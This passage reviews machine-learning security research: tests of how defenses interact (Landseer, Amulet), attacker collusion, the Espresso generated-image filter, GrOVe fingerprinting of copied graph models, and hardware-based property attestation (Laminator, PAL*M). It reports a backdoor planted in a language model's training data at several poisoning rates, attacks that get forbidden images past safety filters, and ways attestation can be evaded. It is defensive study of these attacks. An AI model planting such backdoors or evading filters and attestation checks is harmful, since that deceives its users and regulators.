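Researchers at Purdue University have since tested many of the same pairs. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, describe software that applies defenses in sequence and measures how well each one still works. They surveyed 35 defenses, got 11 of them running together and tried more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10. Eleven of their pairs overlap with those that Duddu and colleagues considered:

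| Pair | Def\Con's prediction | Earlier experiment | Landseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor watermark, adversarial training | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| Backdoor watermark, pruning | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| Adversarial training, pruning | Compatible | Conflict | Conflict |
| Adversarial training, fingerprint | Compatible | Compatible | Conflict |
| Adversarial training, explanations | Compatible | Compatible | Conflict |
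| Differential privacy, fingerprint | Compatible | Compatible | Conflict |
| Backdoor watermark, explanations | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Differential privacy, explanations | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Pruning, fingerprint | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Pruning, explanations | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Fingerprint, explanations | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |

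Landseer's results match the earlier experiments on eight of the eleven pairs. They match Def\Con's predictions on only seven, because the result for the pair of adversarial training and pruning matches the experiment but not the prediction. If Landseer's results are all correct, Def\Con identified every compatible pair but only two of the six conflicts, both involving a backdoor watermark. Its balanced accuracy would then be 67%.

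The two groups used different images, models and, in some cases, defenses. For explanations, Sharma and colleagues used DeepSHAP, while Duddu and colleagues used DeepLift. But the two groups' results on explanations disagree less than they seem to. In the experiment by Duddu and colleagues, adversarial training raised the error of the explanations on clothing from 0.12 to 0.22, although it lowered the error on faces. Duddu and colleagues counted this pair as compatible, even though their own rule treats a clear loss on either dataset as a conflict.

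The two disagreements about fingerprints are harder to explain. Duddu and colleagues took both results from Szyller and Asokan, who had checked that the fingerprint still worked but had not measured robustness or privacy alongside it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this gap may matter, but reading a fingerprint does not change the model, so it cannot make the model less robust or less private. Landseer's differential privacy was also very weak, which should disturb a fingerprint less. Its privacy budget was 50, while Duddu and colleagues used 1.4 and 2.9 (lower is stricter).

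Some of Landseer's conflicts may be noise. Sharma and colleagues count a drop of more than 2% as a conflict, but when they reproduce a published defense, they treat a difference of up to 3% as normal variation between runs. They don't report the measured values for the conflicting pairs or how many times they ran each pair.

Landseer also shows that the stage at which a defense is applied matters. Combining adversarial training with outlier removal before training improved both defenses, whereas pruning the model after training conflicted with adversarial training.

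Sharma and colleagues, who cite the 2024 preprint of Def\Con, say that earlier work had not examined the order of defenses within a stage. No earlier experiments had, but the published version of Def\Con does check different orders theoretically. The paper leaves unclear whether order matters. In the main text, a global change conflicts with whatever came before it at the same stage, so order matters. In the formal appendix, two defenses conflict only if both make global changes, so order makes no difference.

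Landseer provides the first measurements. Removing outliers before adding a watermark gave better results than removing them afterwards, but only if the model also had adversarial training or pruning. Def\Con could not have predicted this because it evaluates defenses two at a time, and the effect appears only with a third.

### Amulet, a library for measuring interactions

Landseer tests defenses against each other, while the Python library Amulet measures the unintended interactions that the survey's guideline is meant to predict. Asim Waheed of the University of Waterloo developed Amulet with Duddu and Szyller. Intel's only stated involvement is that Szyller did the work while at Intel Labs.

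The library covers the survey's eight risks. It has attacks for all of them except unfairness, which it measures directly, and defenses for all except attribute inference and distribution inference. It includes image, census and text datasets, and models ranging from small image networks to a language model with three billion parameters. To test an interaction, a user trains one ordinary model and one with the defense, runs the attack for a different risk on both, and compares the scores. All attacks and defenses use the same format, so swapping one for another takes little new code.

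*Amulet* reports three such tests on images and census data. In the first, adversarial training had no clear effect on attribute inference. On census data, the attack's balanced accuracy rose by about two percentage points for both race and sex. On face photographs, it rose from 67% to 72% for race at one strength of adversarial training but fell to 68% at the highest strength. The results varied by several points between runs.

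The second test examined how adversarial training affects model theft. It measured fidelity, the share of inputs on which the stolen copy and the original give the same answer. Fidelity rose with stronger adversarial training on three of four datasets, and Waheed, Duddu and Szyller suggest that the defense may make theft easier. Duddu had said the same in his conference slides.

But the test gives no fidelity figure for a model without adversarial training. The third test does: copies of models without it reached 99% fidelity on census data and 87% on CIFAR-10. With adversarial training, the figures were 95% to 98% and 79% to 87%. The two tests may differ in other ways, but together they don't show that adversarial training made these models easier to steal. On face photographs, the strongest adversarial training gave nearly 100% fidelity, but the original's accuracy had fallen from 83% to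 66%, so the thief would be copying a much less accurate model.

In the third test, removing outliers barely affected theft. Dropping 40% of the census records cut the model's accuracy from 85% to 78%, but fidelity stayed at 99%.

The clearest result comes from the language model, which had to judge whether a piece of text was positive or negative. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller planted a backdoor in its training data and checked whether differential privacy would suppress it:

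| Share of training records poisoned | Backdoor success without a defense | With strict privacy (budget of 1) | With looser privacy (budget of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.9% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 99.95% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 5% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |

Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, so the protection weakens as more records push the model in the same direction. Testing at only one of these levels would have made the defense look either excellent or useless. Strict privacy also reduced accuracy by up to 7.6 points, compared with at most two for the looser setting.

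Def\Con's fourth question allows only a yes or a no, which is a problem for differential privacy and backdoors. Duddu and colleagues answer yes, but the language model results suggest that the answer depends on how many records carry the backdoor. A hospital that plans to use a backdoor watermark with differential privacy would have to test its own settings.

Amulet cannot yet combine two defenses that act during training, such as adversarial training and differential privacy. Duddu and colleagues also excluded such pairs when they tested Def\Con.

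### Attackers who work together

In a 2026 survey, Duddu and colleagues study collusion between attackers, in which one carries out an attack and another uses the result to improve a different attack. They describe two types. In train-test collusion, one attacker poisons the training data to make another's later attack on the finished model more effective. In test-time collusion, both attackers target the finished model, and what one learns helps the other. For example, someone who has worked out which patients were in the hospital's training data could pass that knowledge to someone who wants to infer those patients' race.

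For train-test collusion, the survey reuses three of the factors behind overfitting and memorization: tail length, and how far a model's outputs differ between datasets and between groups of people. It leaves out factors that an attacker cannot easily control, such as the size of the model. For test-time collusion it adds four factors, all of which describe what an attacker knows:

- how good the attacker's own data is, for example whether it overlaps with the training data
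- how closely that data matches the distribution of the training data
- how closely the attacker's copy of the model matches the original's behavior
- how closely the copy matches the original's architecture.

The guideline again compares arrows. Matching arrows mean the two attackers have a reason to collude, and opposite arrows mean collusion is unlikely. If the attacks share no factor, the guideline can't be used to predict whether the attackers will collude. Duddu and colleagues used it to explain 40 earlier papers, 28 on train-test collusion and 12 on test-time collusion.

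They then tested five cases that nobody had studied:

| First attack | Second attack | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Model theft | No benefit |
| Model theft | Distribution inference | Benefit |
| Data reconstruction | Membership inference | Benefit |
| Data reconstruction | Attribute inference | Benefit |
| Data reconstruction | Distribution inference | Benefit |

The survey reports that the experiments confirmed all five predictions. The one about poisoning and theft is the most informative because it is the only prediction that an attack will not help. Poisoning adds rare records to the training data, and a stolen copy tends to learn rare records badly.

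The other four are easier to get right. The survey lists 30 pairs of test-time attacks and predicts a benefit for every one, because each of the four new factors is a kind of knowledge and more knowledge helps the second attacker. A hospital can therefore use the guideline to see what one attacker might pass to another, but not to decide which pairs of attackers it can safely ignore. The guideline also does not predict how much the second attacker would gain.

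## Tools for filtering images, verifying ownership and proving claims

Defenses often conflict because one changes a model that the other depends on. Duddu also helped build tools that leave the trained model unchanged. Espresso filters the pictures an image generator produces, and GrOVe checks whether one model is a copy of another. Several attestation systems let a developer prove claims about a model or its data.

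### Espresso, a filter for generated images

A text-to-image model learns from pictures from the internet, so it can produce violent scenes, copyrighted characters or fake photographs of celebrities. Developers can retrain the model to suppress such concepts, or check each finished picture and replace the unacceptable ones. *Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach. It won a best paper award at a security conference in 2025, according to Duddu's home page.

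The filter uses CLIP, an existing model that turns both pictures and text into embeddings and places a picture close to text that describes it. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, has a filter that appears to measure only how close a picture is to each forbidden concept. An attacker can escape it by moving the picture away in any direction. Espresso compares the picture with two texts, one unacceptable and one acceptable, such as "R2D2" and "robot" or "violence" and "peaceful". It calculates

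$$g=\frac{e^{100\,s_u}}{e^{100\,s_u}+e^{100\,s_a}}$$

where *s<sub>u</sub>* and *s<sub>a</sub>* are the picture's similarities to the unacceptable and the acceptable text. If *g* is above 1/2, Espresso shows a replacement picture. The factor of 100 magnifies small differences: similarities of 0.25 and 0.22 give a *g* of 0.95.

Das and colleagues then tuned CLIP to push the two texts further apart, which makes it harder for an attacker to shift a picture from one text toward the other. The tuning used ten prompts of each kind, with one picture per prompt, and took about nine minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

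They compared Espresso with seven methods that alter the image model, using 11 concepts. Their attacker has a full copy of the generator and its defense, and searches for prompts that get a forbidden picture through, but cannot edit the picture itself. The table gives averages over the 11 concepts for Espresso and the three methods that did best on ordinary prompts:

| Method | Unacceptable content, ordinary prompts (0 is best) | Unacceptable content, strongest attack (0 is best) | Image quality (1 is best) |
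|---|---|---|---|
| Espresso | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Safe Diffusion | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Moderator | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The first two columns favor Espresso because their scores come from an unmodified CLIP model that makes the same comparison as the filter. Das and colleagues say the strongest attack defeats all seven rival methods, but on average the attack made no difference to Moderator. Moderator failed on nudity and violence with or without the attack and did well on most of the characters and celebrities.

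The Espresso paper describes the filter's loss of quality as small, although its average score is well below that of Unified Concept Editing. Most of the loss came from ambiguous names. "Nemo" and "Captain Marvel" each scored 0.37, and changing them to "Nemo fish" and "Captain Marvel female superhero" raised the scores to 0.97 and 0.90 on a separate set of prompts.

Das and colleagues also tested Espresso against Unsafe Diffusion, a rival filter trained on 776 pictures. Espresso missed 14% of the nude pictures and 20% of the violent ones, while Unsafe Diffusion missed 39% and 90%. Espresso did worse on vaguer concepts, missing 42% of hateful and 53% of disturbing pictures. It also blocked between 1% and 8% of harmless pictures, depending on the concept, compared with 1% for Unsafe Diffusion. Espresso is more robust than its rivals, but an attack designed for filters still got 40% of nude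 and 70% of disturbing pictures past it.

There is also a mathematical guarantee, for an imaginary attacker who can alter a picture's embedding *x* directly. The filter still blocks the picture if the alteration is no longer than

$$\frac{2m}{100+2m}\,\lVert x\rVert$$

where *m* is the amount by which *g* exceeds 1/2. Even when the filter is certain, *m* is only 1/2 and the guarantee covers less than 1% of the embedding's length. Embeddings had an average length of 17, so that is about 0.17, while acceptable and unacceptable pictures lay at least 7 apart. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and expect the filter to withstand much more in practice.

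### GrOVe, a test for copied models

A graph neural network produces an embedding for each node of a graph, such as a paper in a citation network. A competitor can query the network and train a copy to produce the same embeddings. In *GrOVe*, Waheed, Duddu and Asokan (2023) use the embeddings as a fingerprint. They found that two networks with the same architecture, trained separately on the same data, still gave clearly different embeddings, while a copy's embeddings overlapped with the original's. The fingerprint therefore identifies a particular model, so someone who independently trains a model on the same public data should not be wrongly accused of theft.

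Measuring the distance between embeddings was not enough, because the distances for copies and for independent models overlapped. Waheed and colleagues instead trained a small classifier, which works in four steps:

1. Feed the same graph to the original and the suspect model.
2. For each node, subtract one embedding from the other and square each difference.
3. Let the classifier label each node's pair of embeddings "similar" or "not similar".
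4. Call the suspect a copy if more than half of the pairs are similar.

The exact threshold hardly matters, because about 90% of pairs were similar for a copy and about 10% for an independent model.

Waheed and colleagues tested GrOVe on six datasets and three architectures. To make false positives more likely, they trained the independent models on the same data as the original model. GrOVe identified every copy, but it also wrongly flagged 3.4% of independent models as copies on Amazon shopping data, 2.2% on a graph that links papers by the same author, and at most 0.2% on the other four datasets.

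Waheed and colleagues then tried to disguise the copies. Retraining a copy on new data did not hide it, and neither did making a copy of the copy. Pruning did work against the basic version of GrOVe, which on most datasets began to miss copies once the thief had removed 20% to 30% of the weights. Adding pruned copies to the classifier's training data almost completely solved this for pruning of up to 40%. Copies pruned further lost more than five points of accuracy. The researchers also tried to train a copy whose embeddings followed a different pattern, but they couldn't get the embeddings to change, so that test is weak evidence about whether a more skilled thief could evade GrOVe.

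GrOVe assumes that a thief wants a close imitation, so it might miss a copy that performs the same task but often disagrees with the original. It also needs every owner to register a time-stamped code for their model before using the model, which stops someone from claiming a model that existed before their own. In a dispute, a trusted third party examines both models. Owners who refuse to hand over their models could run the checks with cryptography or in a trusted execution environment (a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of what code it ran), though Waheed and colleagues did not build either option.

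### Proving a claim about secret data

Regulators face a similar problem. Suppose a regulator requires half of the hospital's training records to come from women. The hospital can't hand over its patients' records, and the regulator has no reason to trust its claim. Companies already publish model cards and datasheets describing a model's accuracy or the make-up of its data, but they write these themselves. In the slides for *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, Duddu argues that new AI rules require developers to demonstrate such properties, and that developers need technical means to do so.

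Duddu uses the term "property attestation" for evidence that lets an outsider check a claim about a model or its data without seeing confidential material. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) tried three ways to check the share of women or white people in the training data, or the average number of links per node in a graph.

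The statistical method uses distribution inference, normally an attack, as an audit. The regulator trains 1,000 models on its own data, varying the share of women in the data, and then trains a classifier to tell from a model's first-layer weights whether its training data had the required share. The hospital has to give the regulator its model but not its data. Training the 1,000 models took between 50 minutes and three hours, and the regulator can reuse the classifier for other developers.

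The method works badly when the required share is 50%, where a regulator would most need it. Duddu and colleagues had to count neighboring values as matches, so a claim of 50% women passes if the true share is anywhere from 40% to 60%. When they set the classifier to accept at most 5% of false claims, it accepted only 14% of true claims of a 50% share on census data and 43% on hand X-rays. It was perfect on census data only when the group made up none or all of the records.

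A dishonest hospital could also alter the first layer slightly and retrain the others to restore accuracy. On the citation graph, this fooled the original classifier every time. After Duddu and colleagues retrained the classifier on altered models, it no longer accepted any on the citation graph. They consider the retrained classifier robust, but in most of the census tests it still accepted more than 5% of altered models, and in some cases 35%.

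The cryptographic method makes no such errors. The hospital splits every number into two shares that look random and sends them to two separate servers. For example, with arithmetic that wraps around at 100, it could split 37 into 81 and 56, which add up to 137 and wrap around to 37. The servers count the women and train the model together without either one seeing a record. They have to do the training because the hospital could otherwise pass the check with one dataset and train on another. Counting takes few resources, but training even these small networks took 18 to 35 minutes and moved 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of data. The method also requires the two servers to follow the rules and not pool their shares.

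The hybrid method starts with the statistical test and lets developers who fail it appeal to the cryptographic method. Alternatively, the regulator can set the test to reject few honest developers and use cryptography to spot-check those it accepts. How much cryptography this avoids depends on how well the statistical test works. An honest hospital whose data resembled the census data and was 50% women would have to appeal 86% of the time. Under the appeal system, nobody rechecks a false claim that passes the statistical test.

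### Laminator, step by step

*Deployment Concerns in Machine Learning Systems* concludes that cryptographic methods are too inefficient and that machine-learning methods are ineffective and easy to evade. It recommends trusted execution environments instead. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built the first system for property attestation based on a trusted execution environment, using Intel's SGX. SGX lets a program run in an enclave, an area of memory that the computer's owner and operating system can neither read nor change. The assumed attacker is a dishonest developer who controls everything on the computer except the enclave.

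Suppose the hospital claims that its model is 90% accurate on a named test set of 1,000 records, which a medical association has certified as suitable. The proof has four steps:

1. The hospital loads a measuring program into the enclave. The processor computes the program's hash, a short code that changes if anything in the program changes.
2. The program reads in the model and the test set and hashes both as it reads them, so the hospital can't swap a file after the check.
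3. The program runs the model on the 1,000 records and counts 900 correct answers.
4. The hardware signs a statement that contains the program's hash, the hashes of the model and the test set, and the figure of 90%.

The regulator checks that the signature traces back to Intel, that the program is on an approved list and is authorized to produce claims about accuracy, and that the test set's hash matches the certified hash. It doesn't need to see the model or any records.

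Each kind of cheating fails a different check. If the hospital uses easier records, the test set's hash won't match. If it changes the result from 90% to 95%, the signature fails, and if it rewrites the program to report 95%, the program is no longer on the list. The hospital could still test a good model and then use a worse one on patients. To rule this out, a clinic needs a second signed statement with each prediction, showing that the prediction came from a model with the same hash as the tested one.

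Laminator covers six kinds of claim, and Duddu and colleagues timed four of them:

| Claim | What the signed statement links | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up of the training data | Data and the share of each group | 0.4% to 2% |
| How the developer trained the model | Data, settings and finished model | At most 0.3% |
| Accuracy | Model, test set and score | At most 0.4% |
| Fairness | Model, test set and difference between groups | Not measured |
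| Resistance to altered inputs | Model, altered test set and score | Not measured |
| Source of a prediction | Model, input and output | 40% to 3,955% |

These percentages compare a job running in an enclave with and without Laminator, so they exclude the overhead of moving the job into the enclave. The jobs were slow even without Laminator. Training a text model with only two million parameters took 59 hours, and Laminator added an eighth of a second.

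Single predictions are the exception because a hardware signature takes about 30 milliseconds, while the smallest model answers in less than one. Duddu and colleagues suggest signing many predictions at once, or having the hardware certify a software key that then signs each prediction. With a software key, the added time for the smallest model fell to 0.88 milliseconds, which is still a 117% increase based on the paper's timings, although the paper lists it as 1.17%. For the largest image model, the increase was 29%, mostly from hashing the model again for every prediction.

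### What a signature can't prove

A signed statement shows that a certain program ran on certain files. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make the program correct. If the hospital proves that it trained with differential privacy, its code may still contain a mistake that weakens the protection. The enclave also can't verify that the files describe real patients. A hospital could invent records for women and get a valid signature for a dataset that is 50% female, so Laminator also relies on outside certificates for facts such as where the data came from.

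The regulator also has to choose the right property. A fairness statement in Laminator covers only one definition of fairness, and a model can satisfy one definition while failing another. Duddu says in the thesis that outsiders should be able to verify which defenses a developer has used and whether the developer has accounted for their unintended interactions. Laminator could supply part of this evidence, for example by measuring fairness after the hospital has trained with differential privacy, but the regulator would have to know to request proof of both the private training and the fairness measurement.

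The other weakness is the hardware. Anyone who extracts the signing key can produce false statements that look genuine, and researchers extracted keys from Intel's SGX in 2018 with an attack called Foreshadow. In their 2023 work on training data, Duddu and colleagues ruled out trusted execution environments because of side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signs such as timing or memory use. A year later they used these environments in Laminator without solving this problem. They argue that leaks of patient data through side channels are not a new risk, since Laminator puts no extra data in the enclave. They accept that a leaked key would undermine the proofs, and leave it to the manufacturer to prevent this.

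### Extending the proofs to generative models

Laminator is too slow for large language models because it must run the whole computation in one enclave. These models train on GPUs, and their datasets can exceed 800 gigabytes. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), including Duddu and Asokan, replaced the enclave with a protected virtual machine, using Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU that can attest to its own configuration.

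The dataset stays on an ordinary disk that the developer controls. Training reads its records in random order, so an ordinary hash of the records would differ each time. PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the results in a way that doesn't depend on order. As a simplified example, if three records have hashes of 12, 30 and 7, their sum is 49 in any order. If the developer changes a record on the disk, the total no longer matches.

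PAL\*M can attest to fine-tuning, to compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely, and to whole chat sessions. It made common operations take less than 11% longer. Chantasantitam and colleagues verified the protocol with a program called Tamarin, assuming that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as intended. They exclude side channels and physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the memory connections or swapping the GPU. This is a serious gap when the developer owns the computer, because the developer then has both a reason to cheat and physical access to the machine.

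A proof can also become outdated while a model is running. Chantasantitam (2026) points out in *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems* that existing hardware methods can't detect run-time attacks, such as loading a malicious version of the model or corrupting its weights in memory.

*KNOX* (2026) extends hardware attestation to systems in which several models work through a task in steps. It records every step, including which model planned the work, which carried it out and which checked it against the regulations. The hardware certifies a signing key once, at startup, much as Laminator proposed for predictions. That key then signs the record of each run, so a regulator can detect whether anyone has removed, reordered or changed a step.
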